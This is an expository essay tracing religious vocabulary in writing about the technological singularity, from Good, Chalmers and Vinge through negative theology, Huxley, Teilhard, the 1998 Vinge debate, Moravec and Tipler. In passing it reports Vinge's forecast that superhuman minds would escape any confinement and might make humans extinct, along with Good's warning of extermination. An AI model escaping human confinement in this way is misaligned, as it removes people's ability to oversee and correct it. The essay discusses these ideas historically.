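# Religious language in writing about the technological singularity

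## What the singularity is and what it means to call God indescribable

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. Scientists and novelists have discussed it since the 1950s, and by 2026 several leaders of AI companies were saying that it had begun. People who forecast it often borrow words from religion, such as transcendence, spirit, heaven and resurrection, and some add that nobody can describe what comes after it. In 2012 the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared this claim with what medieval theologians said about God and the afterlife. The idea of the singularity comes from a short argument about machine design, while the idea that God is indescribable comes from a religious tradition at least fifteen centuries old.

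### The intelligence explosion

The machine argument starts with the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he imagined a machine that could design a better machine than itself, and expected an "explosion" to follow. He thought people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work any more. This could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

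In 1965 Good tightened the reasoning and used the term "intelligence explosion", which stuck. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. After the first such machine, people would never need to invent anything again. Nothing in this reasoning is religious, but Good also wrote that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

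In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. The argument also assumes that one can rank a mouse, a person and a machine on a single measure of intelligence, which Chalmers admits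 people might question but adopts as a simplification.

Chalmers credits a separate argument, based on speed, to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose a machine takes two years to build a successor that thinks twice as fast. The successor does the same amount of work in one calendar year, the next generation takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. That would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Physics imposes limits, as Chalmers says, so the argument supports at most a fast rise towards them.

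Newer accounts of the singularity discuss bottlenecks more. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes an explosion that better AI software can drive alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Improving chip production has the longest delays because it requires building factories.

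### Three meanings of one word

Some writers use "singularity" to mean something other than Good's loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who sides with Good, divides uses of the term into three schools and describes a modest and a strong claim for each.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself, so that the future will bring more change than people's intuitions allow for. In its strong form it adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that one can therefore date the arrival of artificial intelligence with fair precision. The intelligence-explosion school takes over Good's loop, and its strong claim borrows from nuclear physics. If each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away like a chain reaction.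 (Below one, it fizzles.)

The event-horizon school follows the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity". Its modest claim is that minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that you would have to be as clever as such a mind to know what it will do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. However, a weak player can still predict fairly confidently that they will lose.

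The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends today's curves to the year 2099, past the arrival of minds smarter than ours. The event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict that period, and an intelligence explosion would exceed the pace the forecaster assumes. A writer who dates events after the singularity and also warns that nobody can know anything about them has to soften one of the two claims. Yudkowsky listed a fourth meaning only to make fun of it, the casual reader's impression that some nerds expect a huge, unspecified event, or "geek religion" for short.

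Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that careful accounts of the singularity share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Eden argues that the idea of discontinuity comes from the physics of black holes rather than from mathematics. Not even light can escape from within a black hole's boundary, called the event horizon, so an observer outside cannot see what happens inside. Eden also notes that "singularity" is used for two opposite futures, an often grim one in which software surpasses us and a usually happy one in which people merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves.

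The happy version belongs to transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Transhumanists hope for posthumans, who would be descendants of humans, or uploaded humans, with abilities far beyond ours. Uploading means copying the organisation of a person's brain into a computer so that the person, or a copy, runs as software. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes doing this by replacing the brain part by part over time, or by scanning it and loading the result into a computer. For Chalmers, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person are life-or-death questions. These questions also help explain how Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, could write of forecasters who expect "perhaps even human nature itself" to change by the middle of this century.

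### Saying what God is not

Negative theology, also called apophatic theology, speaks of God by saying what God is not, because it holds that no positive description fits. A philosopher, probably from Syria, wrote its most influential Christian text around the year 500 under the name of Dionysius the Areopagite, an Athenian whom St Paul had converted in the first century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pseudo-Dionysius the Areopagite*, the false name gave the writings almost apostolic authority in the Middle Ages.

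In *The Mystical Theology*, Dionysius the Areopagite denies first the crudest things people say of God and then the loftier ones, as a sculptor brings out a figure by cutting away what hides it. He denies that God is a body or has shape, place or bulk. He then denies that God is soul or mind, number or order, great or small, truth, wisdom, oneness or goodness. Finally, he sets aside the denials too, because he says the cause of all things is above every assertion and every negation.

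Dionysius denies in one chapter that God is without life, and in the next that God lives. These denials are consistent if we distinguish a negation from a privation, which is the absence of something that could have been there, as when a body is lifeless. When Dionysius denies that God lives, he means that the contrast between living and lifeless does not apply to God, not that God is dead. Seven centuries later, Maimonides used a more everyday example in *Guide for the Perplexed* (Friedländer's translation, 1904), "This wall does not see." The wall is not blind, because a wall could never have had sight.

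Moses Maimonides (1138–1204), a Jewish philosopher and jurist, also gave arguments, whereas Dionysius mostly gives denials. He thought that one can prove that God exists, but that the proof does not show what God is, because God has no parts of any kind. This doctrine is called divine simplicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Maimonides*, he argued that if God were a compound of two things, something prior to God would have had to bring them together and keep them together, which is absurd. Attributes count as parts here, so a God who had wisdom and power as separate attributes would be a compound. Nor can anyone define God, because a definition puts a thing in a wider class (a human is a kind of animal) and no class is wider than God. A positive predicate has to pick out a thing's essence, part of that essence, or a passing property, and Maimonides argues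 that it can pick out none of these in God.

Feser (2025) reads the *Guide* as trying to derive a purely negative theology from simplicity alone. Other believers in simplicity draw a different conclusion. According to the reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Divine Simplicity*, a God who depends on nothing must *be* his attributes rather than have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Simplicity* similarly describes God as being, in his entirety, whatever one attributes to him. "God is wise" could then be a positive truth about a God without parts. Maimonides knew a formula of this kind and thought that people who used it affirmed one God in words while believing in many. But if the formula is coherent, Maimonides needs a premise beyond simplicity to rule out positive predicates.

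Maimonides holds that God resembles nothing else. The strength of a person and of a crane can be measured in the same units, but he denies that God's power belongs on any such scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that it is not even true that God's power is greater than ours, if that means God is a bigger and stronger version of something in creation. Negative theology differs in this way from ordinary praise, because someone who calls God great beyond words still places God at the top of a scale, too high to describe. Chalmers's AI++, by contrast, does have a place on a scale, above humans as humans are above mice.

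Maimonides still leaves a believer a good deal to say about God, because negations carry information. If you know that something is in a house, and someone tells you that it is neither plant nor mineral, you have learned something about it. So Maimonides reads "God is living" as "not dead", and "God has power, wisdom and will" as "not feeble, ignorant or hasty". These double negatives do not turn back into positives, because they are like saying that a wall does not see, which does not mean that the wall is blind. In the same way, God neither lacks power nor has it in any way comparable to ours.

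The other kind of statement Maimonides permits describes what God does, which he calls an attribute of action. Fire softens wax, hardens clay and blackens sugar, but nobody concludes from this that fire is soft, hard and black. Similarly, people may call God merciful because nature, God's work, has merciful features, without claiming to know anything about God's inner character. Maimonides ultimately distrusts even negations, because a list of them makes God seem complex, and he calls silence the highest praise. He still considers daily prayer mandatory, because he knew that a religion of silent reflection would never last among ordinary people.

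### The puzzle of ineffability

Something is ineffable if it cannot be put into words, but calling anything ineffable raises an old problem. Augustine described it in *De doctrina christiana*, before Dionysius wrote. If God is unspeakable, one should not even call him "unspeakable", because that is already speaking of him. Augustine advised passing over the contradiction in silence rather than explaining it away, though he added that God still accepts human praise.

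William Alston's *Ineffability* (1956) uses a dialogue to challenge the philosopher W. T. Stace, who held that no concepts apply to God and that every statement of the form "God is x" is false. "God is ineffable" has that form, so if it is true, Stace is wrong. Mystics could be read as exaggerating, as when someone says "Jane is impossible" and means that she is hard to get along with, but Stace did not want to read them that way. The sceptic in Alston's dialogue then argues that to use "God" with understanding, a speaker must be able to say which being is meant, for instance the first cause or the judge of our sins, and any such phrase already describes God. The mystic suggests "the object of worship", which seems to describe nothing. The sceptic replies that this phrase still points us to worshippers, who have plenty to say about what they worship.

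The philosopher of religion John Hick replied that "ineffable" is a merely formal predicate, which does not describe what God is like. Gäb (2017), in *The paradox of ineffability*, finds this unconvincing, since ineffability is supposed to set God apart from everything else. Gäb instead applies ineffability to statements about God, arguing that no human language can express some truths about God. The claim that such truths exist is not itself one of them, so the contradiction goes away. Gäb draws this answer from Dionysius but concedes that Dionysius might not have endorsed it. The claim is also much weaker than "nothing can be said" about God, which many mystics do say. Gäb replies that they say it in the middle of long discussions of God.

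### Unpredictable, incomprehensible, indescribable

Gäb also distinguishes between lacking a word and lacking a concept. Ancient Greek had no words for a computer crash, but its speakers could have learned to describe one. The two-dimensional creatures in Edwin Abbott's *Flatland* could never acquire the concept of space. Together with Vinge's limit on prediction, this distinction means that "beyond description" can express three claims of different strength: that we can't predict something, that we lack a word for it, or that we can't acquire the concept. The example of a family about to move house with its dog illustrates the differences.

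1. **Unpredictable.** The neighbours do not know when the family is going, or where. They lack facts, and once somebody tells them they understand everything.

2. **Incomprehensible to us.** The dog will never grasp what a mortgage is, or a job offer in another city. No amount of patient explanation helps, because the dog cannot form the concepts. The people in the house can describe the whole business perfectly well. Humans might stand to a far greater intelligence as the dog stands to the family.

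3. **Indescribable.** Nobody could truly say what the move is: not the neighbours, not the family, not any mind however great. No house move is like this, and the example breaks down. Stace made the claim about God when he wrote that no mind could understand God's mystery. Gäb rejects it, holding that whatever we cannot express, some greater mind could.

Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for a stronger one. A lottery draw is unpredictable, but a child can read out the numbers afterwards. People and animals can also foresee things they don't understand. A dog that hides when the suitcases come out correctly predicts a trip it will never understand.

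## Huxley, Teilhard and Vinge: science as religion and the limit on prediction (1927–1993)

Ray Kurzweil, who did the most to make the singularity famous, combined two older lines of thought that for decades had little to do with each other. In one, writers gave science the task of fulfilling hopes that had belonged to religion, such as the resurrection of the dead. In the other, mathematicians suspected that technology would one day change too fast for anyone to forecast.

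### Fedorov and the duty to raise the dead

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a librarian in Moscow and a devout Orthodox Christian. He thought all people shared a single task, to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. People would learn to control the forces of nature, find the scattered particles of their ancestors' bodies and put them back together. Each generation would resurrect its own parents. Fedorov also wanted to settle other planets to make room for the living and the resurrected. As a practical first step, he proposed after the Russian famine of 1891 that armies use their explosives to make rain.

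Fedorov kept almost all of the Christian promise and expected all the dead to rise in their own bodies. But he thought people should work to raise them rather than wait, because God would not do by miracle what people could do for themselves. He read the Last Judgement as a warning of what would happen if they failed to try. He also thought the result could be described, because the dead would return as the people they had been. His followers published his papers after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, but a book-length selection in English came out only in 1990, so he is better seen as a forerunner of the English-speaking futurists than as a source for them.

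### Huxley's belief in transhumanism

The English biologist Julian Huxley (1887–1975), later the first head of UNESCO, argued in *Religion without Revelation* (1927) that religion grows out of a sense of the sacred, which people can have without believing in a personal God or in truths revealed by one. He kept the Trinity as a set of symbols, in which the Father stood for the forces of nature, the Holy Ghost for human ideals, and the Son for human nature, which connects the two.

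Thirty years later, Huxley named this outlook in *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015). He starts from evolution, writing that the universe is becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. This leaves humans with a job they cannot refuse, which is to realise human possibilities as fully as they can. He compares their position to being made managing director of the business of evolution without being asked. The means he proposes are mostly modest and include better education, healthier lives, towns that are not ugly, and a population policy that puts "quality of people" before quantity. He also wants to teach people how to have spiritual experiences, suggesting that they could learn a technique for mystical ecstasy as they do for dancing or tennis. He does not mention computers or living forever.

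Huxley's wording is still often religious. He writes that great men of the past have given us only "Pisgah glimpses" of what is possible, a reference to the mountain from which Moses saw the promised land he would never enter. He also says that humans have a cosmic duty and a destiny. The last paragraph opens with a creed, "I believe in transhumanism", and predicts a new kind of existence once enough people can truly say it. The title of the book in which the essay appeared, *New Bottles for New Wine*, plays on a saying of Jesus.

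Huxley thought science gave him something the older faiths lacked. He wrote that people had always eased their misery with hopes that were generally unjustified, and that a scientific study of what humans can become would "make our hopes rational". This boast also committed him to hopes that could lose their scientific support.

Dante coined an older relative of the word "transhumanism" in the first canto of the *Paradiso*. He used the verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for what happened to him on his way up to heaven, and added at once that words could not express it. Huxley, by contrast, wants to explore and map human possibility as geographers mapped the earth. He does say that the new existence will be as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human whose fossils came from a cave near Beijing. Peking man presumably could not have understood a parliament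 or a symphony, but Huxley does not conclude that we should be silent about what comes next.

### Teilhard's Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, helped study the Peking fossils. He wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, around 1940, but his superiors would not let him publish it, and it came out only after he died.

Teilhard thought that matter had formed more and more complex arrangements throughout the history of the universe, and that the more complex the arrangement, the richer its inner life. Atoms join into molecules, molecules into cells, and cells into animals with brains. With humans, a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere, spreads over the planet. Because the earth is round and its surface limited, people cannot keep spreading out. They press in on each other, trade and communicate more, and begin to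 think together. In a 1947 essay, he counted the new electronic computers among the things speeding this up. He expected the process to end at what he called the Omega Point, where all minds unite around a single centre but remain distinct persons.

Teilhard goes beyond extrapolation when he claims that Omega must already exist. He argues that people cannot love something that is merely going to happen, and that only a centre outside time could save what evolution has achieved from eventual destruction. He identifies this centre with Christ. Teilhard therefore keeps a personal God, the end of the world and the union of souls, but he replaces the idea that the end breaks in on history from outside with the idea that history grows towards it.

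Huxley and Teilhard became friends after the Second World War. Teilhard borrowed Huxley's phrase about evolution becoming conscious of itself, and Huxley wrote the introduction to the 1959 English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man*. In it he said he could not follow Teilhard in reconciling evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity. The biologist Peter Medawar was harsher, writing in 1961 that Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because he had worked so hard to deceive himself first. In 1962 the Vatican warned Catholics of serious errors in Teilhard's works. Mixing scientific and religious language had lost him credibility with authorities in both fields.

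It is less clear how much later futurists owe to Teilhard. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a history of arguments about the future of AI, credit the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn with showing strong resemblances between Teilhard and believers in the singularity. They describe a direct historical link as possible, and resemblance alone cannot establish more than that.

### A remark in an obituary

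The other line of thought also has an early forerunner, the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he noticed that the world's coal output doubled at regular intervals, and he based a "Law of Acceleration" on this pattern. According to Fisher and Severini, he later extended the law to thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

Most histories of the singularity begin instead with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanisław Ulam wrote a long obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live in the way they were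 used to.

People usually quote this sentence as von Neumann's forecast, but it is weak evidence that he made one. Ulam describes what the conversation was about but doesn't say when it took place or which of the two men put it that way. Ulam (1957) sent an early draft of the piece to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, explaining in a letter that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence just before the quoted one is about a different worry of von Neumann's, that people might one day lose interest in science. Neither sentence mentions intelligent machines.

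In mathematics, "essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small the region around the point. You therefore can't predict the function's value just from knowing that you are near such a point. Ulam may have meant this or may have used "essential" in its everyday sense, but the technical meaning would suit a limit on prediction rather well.

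Ulam also thought von Neumann had been amazingly right about the events that led to the Second World War, but wrong to think another calamity extremely likely straight after it. He wondered whether von Neumann was too purely rational in his view of history.

### Growth that runs out of time

In ordinary mathematics a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving an answer. Some kinds of growth lead to one and others do not, even if they start out looking the same. Suppose that a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its own square:

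dx/dt = kx²

The left side is the speed at which *x* grows, and *k* sets the pace. Let *x* be 1 at the start and *k* be 0.05 per year. The easiest way to solve the equation is to watch 1/*x*, which falls by exactly 0.05 every year:

1/x = 1 − 0.05t

After 10 years 1/*x* is 0.5, so *x* is 2. After 19 years 1/*x* is 0.05 and *x* is 20. In year 20 it reaches zero, and no number *x* has 1/*x* equal to zero. Compare this with exponential growth, dx/dt = 0.05x, which also begins at 5% a year but stays there:

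| Years | Growth with the square of x | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 19 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 19.9 | 200 | 2.7 |
| 20 | undefined | 2.7 |

Under the first rule, the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five and the one after that two and a half, as in Solomonoff's series of ever faster machines. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 20 years. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time and the value always stays finite. After 200 years it has reached about 22,000. A steady doubling, such as that of computer power, is therefore not by itself a reason to expect a singularity in the mathematical sense.

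In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that a curve very like the first one matched estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, so by late 2022 the population had only just passed eight billion. Readers could safely conclude from the infinity only that the formula would stop fitting before the 2026 date.

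### The centre and the edge of a black hole

Vernor Vinge wrote science fiction and taught mathematics at San Diego State University. He liked to tell how, in the 1960s, he proposed a story about the first human with greatly amplified intelligence, and the editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Writing a character with better ideas than the author's own is much harder than writing one who is physically stronger.

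In January 1983 Vinge turned this into a forecast in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Fisher and Severini call this the first published statement that the singularity is inevitable. They also point out that Vinge was more certain that it would happen than of what would cause it, since he said that the technical process could not yet be predicted and that this was not important.

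The comparison needs care because the centre and edge of a black hole are different kinds of thing. At the centre, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density. Physicists call this the singularity, and most take it to mean that the theory fails there and a better one is needed. The edge is the event horizon, which hides everything behind it. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, it lies about three kilometres from the centre. The theory still works at the horizon, and a traveller crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special. A physicist outside can calculate what happens to the traveller next but will never see it.

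A theory thus fails at a singularity, whereas a horizon only blocks the view of what lies beyond it, which may be quite ordinary. Futurists and journalists often confuse the two. For example, ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* says Vinge compared the event to the singularity "at the edge of a black hole", but there is no singularity there. Vinge's term refers to the centre of a black hole, though the impenetrability he had in mind belongs more naturally to the edge.

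Vinge later explained that he had wanted the metaphor to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He denied that anything would become infinite. He agreed that someone who became superhuman would more properly see a horizon, which would move ahead as they moved. He still preferred "singularity" because he doubted that "we" would be the ones who arrived. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to an email list, illustrates this with an embryo. You could call a child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that it would be odd to talk of the embryo walking over a horizon.

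### Vinge's argument of 1993

Vinge gave his idea its best-known form at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

1. Computer hardware improves along a steady curve, and several routes lead from it to superhuman intelligence: a computer that wakes up, a large network that does so, or people who work so closely with computers that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the brain directly.
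2. Better minds make progress faster. Natural selection can try out an idea only by letting animals live or die by it. Humans can ask "what if?" in their heads, which is thousands of times quicker. Machines will run such simulations much faster again.
3. These minds will build still better ones, in less time. This is Good's intelligence explosion.
4. To forecast what someone will do, you have to work out what they will think of. A mind cannot do this for one that thinks of things it never could.
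5. So once smarter minds direct events, our models of the future fail.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the fourth step, which Vinge supports by analogy. He distinguishes "weak" superhumanity, which is a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which is a better kind of mind. He asks whether a dog's mind, running at enormous speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. If it would not, more time to think would not help us anticipate a strongly superhuman mind either. He also reports that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They used to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon. Vinge admits that he has "only analogies to point to" for what happens a month or two after the event.

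The analogies make it plausible that we could not reproduce such a mind's reasoning, but we might still be able to forecast some of its effects. A chess player who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still guess who will win. Vinge himself forecast that superhuman minds would escape any confinement, that humans might die out, and that the new world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability. He also thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban would only ensure somebody else got there first. Fisher and Severini treat this appeal to competition as a separate mechanism, new in 1993, and think Chalmers should have added it to his intelligence and speed explosions.

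Vinge did not treat the singularity as certain. He said that if a single nerve cell does far more computing than most experts believed, hardware might level off early in the 2000s, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also the end of progress. He also thought extinction was possible and some alternatives worse, so he did not present the singularity as salvation. But he still uses religious language. If we could build willing and far more capable slaves, he writes, we would have a universe full of "benevolent gods", and one of his own wishes might be to become one of them. He closes the lecture by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson that God is what mind becomes when it grows beyond the scale of our comprehension. Vinge thus turns the limit on prediction into a definition of God, though this God differs from us by degree, which Maimonides would not have accepted.

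### The debate on Vinge's concept

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week argument followed on the email list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) later reprinted comments by eight of the participants.

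The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated several claims made under the name "the singularity", as Yudkowsky later did. He accepted that technology might one day develop extremely fast and that someone might create superhuman AI, but he doubted that we can predict nothing beyond a certain date. If nothing we do now has foreseeable effects after the singularity, he argued, we have no reason to try to make it go well. He thought we could foresee, for example, that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, we could use economics to predict something about their behavior. Since people would build them, we could also ask what values the builders were likely to give them. Bostrom granted that we might have no idea what it would feel like to live in such a world, but he argued that we could still make useful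 predictions about it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued from physics that we can often learn what a future technology will be unable to do without knowing anything else about it. Einstein's 1905 theory gives strong reasons to think that no machine, however clever, will send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Some computing problems are so hard that even a quantum computer could not solve them in a reasonable time. Nielsen was less confident about politics and society, where forecasts are poor even in the world we know. The limits he described rule out some futures but leave an enormous number open, including good and terrible ones for humans.

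Hanson's own objection came from economics and concerns the growth equation. It can be illustrated by an engineer, human or artificial, whose job is to make itself 1% smarter, over and over. If every step is equally hard, an engineer who is twice as smart finishes each step in half the time, so the growth rate is proportional to the square of *x*. With the numbers used above, the first 1% takes about ten weeks, and the infinite series of steps ends within 20 years. But if the steps get harder as fast as the engineer gets smarter, each one takes ten weeks and growth is only exponential. If they get harder faster than that, growth is slower still.

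Hanson thought that improvement does get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. He noted that average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and that chips had improved at a steady rate for decades even though computers had made engineers much more capable. Humans still did most of the thinking in that period, so these trends don't establish what would happen once machines did it. But they do show that an explosion depends on an assumption about difficulty, and that this assumption might be false. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made the related point that a simple "resistive term" in the equation makes any singularity non-singular. For instance, if you multiply kx² by (1 − x/100), *x* rises steeply and then levels off below 100.

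The philosopher Max More argued that to change the world, a superintelligence would need money, materials and the cooperation of slower people and firms, and would have to wait for the results of experiments. Companies had used computers for decades before anyone could see much effect on productivity. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge said he hoped for a slow transition because it would be safer. But More's constraints would hold only while the new beings depended on people, and Vinge told Benford he thought it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on those who stayed behind.

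Vinge conceded more on whether humans could understand such beings. He had compared us to goldfish, and Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly. Humans have general language and a science of minds, he argued, so another mind could probably explain to us even concepts that we now lack. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, as usual, but saw no point beyond which prediction would be impossible. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this and made a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the same list, found it hard to object to that, and wondered why Vinge still liked the word "unknowable". Vinge said his intuition still favoured the strong version. Later writers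 could do without either version, and Chalmers, answering his critics, defined a singularity simply as an intelligence explosion.

Several participants also noticed similarities between the subject and religion. The novelist Damien Broderick regretted that the expected date fell so close to those proposed by "the superstitious", and asked for hard thinking in place of reverence. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who complained that people ended discussions by saying that nothing can be predicted after the singularity, just as believers end them with "It is the Will of God". The novelist David Brin placed Vinge in a long tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", along with Marxists, eugenicists and enthusiasts for nuclear power and space colonies. Brin then said that he too believed a singularity highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is a reason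 to want one to happen.

Vinge took this surprisingly well. He suspected he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and he thought people who denied having such a bias were deceiving themselves. When the young Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable, Vinge found the view attractive but distrusted it, because many successful ideologies had paired those two claims whether or not they were true. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, worried that the mathematical name encouraged apocalyptic thinking and suggested calling the event "the transcendence". Vinge liked the suggestion because it would stop people from expecting something infinite, but he thought its greatest weakness was that people sometimes associate transcendence with religion.

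## Religious vocabulary in Moravec, Tipler, Kurzweil and Bostrom (1988–2008)

Vinge worried that people would associate "transcendence" with religion, but other futurists used forms of the word in their subtitles. The roboticist Hans Moravec subtitled *Robot* (1999) *Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil followed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*.

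Religious words serve different purposes in these books, and one way to distinguish the purposes is to try replacing the words. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes programs that solve problems by breeding and selecting trial solutions. An engineer has to choose the mutation rate and a few other numbers before such a program starts, and programmers call these numbers "God parameters". "God" is a metaphor here, because calling the numbers "settings" would lose only the humor.

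In other cases, an author keeps a religious word but gives it a physical meaning, for instance by defining the soul as a program that runs on the brain. Replacing the word with its definition doesn't change whether the author's claims are true, though they may no longer offer what a believer hoped for. Sometimes, however, an author claims that something can't be described at all, which leaves no definition to substitute.

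### Raising the dead by computer

Moravec opened *Mind Children* (1988) by predicting that machines would take over from the human race, in a future best described as "postbiological" or even "supernatural". He added that this was how it looked from our present vantage point, so "supernatural" is a metaphor. The machines would amaze us as a radio would have amazed a medieval monk, without breaking any law of nature. Kurzweil uses "magic" in the same way. He compares computer code to the spells in the Harry Potter books, which also fail if one step is wrong, and remarks that technology, unlike a conjuring trick, keeps its power after someone explains it.

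Moravec called the transfer of a mind into a machine "transmigration", an old word for the passage of a soul into a new body, but he described it as surgery. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves as the layer does. The patient presses a button to switch between the layer and the program and check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer. Moravec thought the patient would survive because he held the view now called patternism, that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern is preserved. Critics object that a copy of a person would be somebody else.

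If people are patterns, perhaps the dead can come back. Archaeologists already learn a good deal about people from their bones and rubbish, and Moravec imagined superintelligent archaeologists with instruments fine enough to reconstruct long-dead people in near-perfect detail. He proposed resurrecting people in large numbers with a simulator that could model the surface of the earth atom by atom and run history backwards and forwards. He thought it might be fun to bring back everyone who had ever lived. Fedorov had also wanted to resurrect everyone, but as a duty that children owed to their parents.

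In his book, Moravec redefines "resurrection" as running a person's pattern again, which requires neither God nor a last judgement. It does require evidence of the person, and evidence decays. After ten thousand years, the traces of two people who led slightly different lives might be identical, and no archaeologist could then tell which of them to bring back.

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, avoided this problem in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He defined the soul as a program running on a computer called the brain. Physics limits how much information can fit into a given space with a given amount of energy, and from this limit Tipler calculated that a human being can be in at most 10 to the power of 10⁴⁵ different states. That number is too large to write out but finite, so a large enough computer could run every possible human being. This would include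 everyone who ever lived, along with an enormous number of people who never did, and would not require anyone's physical remains.

Tipler then needed a computer with no upper limit, and he argued that the end of the universe could provide one. In his scenario, the universe stops expanding and collapses after life has spread all through it. Living things could steer the collapse so that it went faster in some directions than in others. Some regions would then be hotter than others, and the difference would supply energy, as it does in a steam engine. This supply would grow without limit as the end approached. Computers could then carry out infinitely many steps in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's series of ever faster machines, and the minds running on them would never experience a last moment. Tipler called the final state the Omega Point, a name he took from Teilhard, and identified it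 with God because it would be everywhere, know everything and control everything. He claimed that physicists could infer the existence of God and the resurrection of the dead by calculation, just as they work out the properties of an electron.

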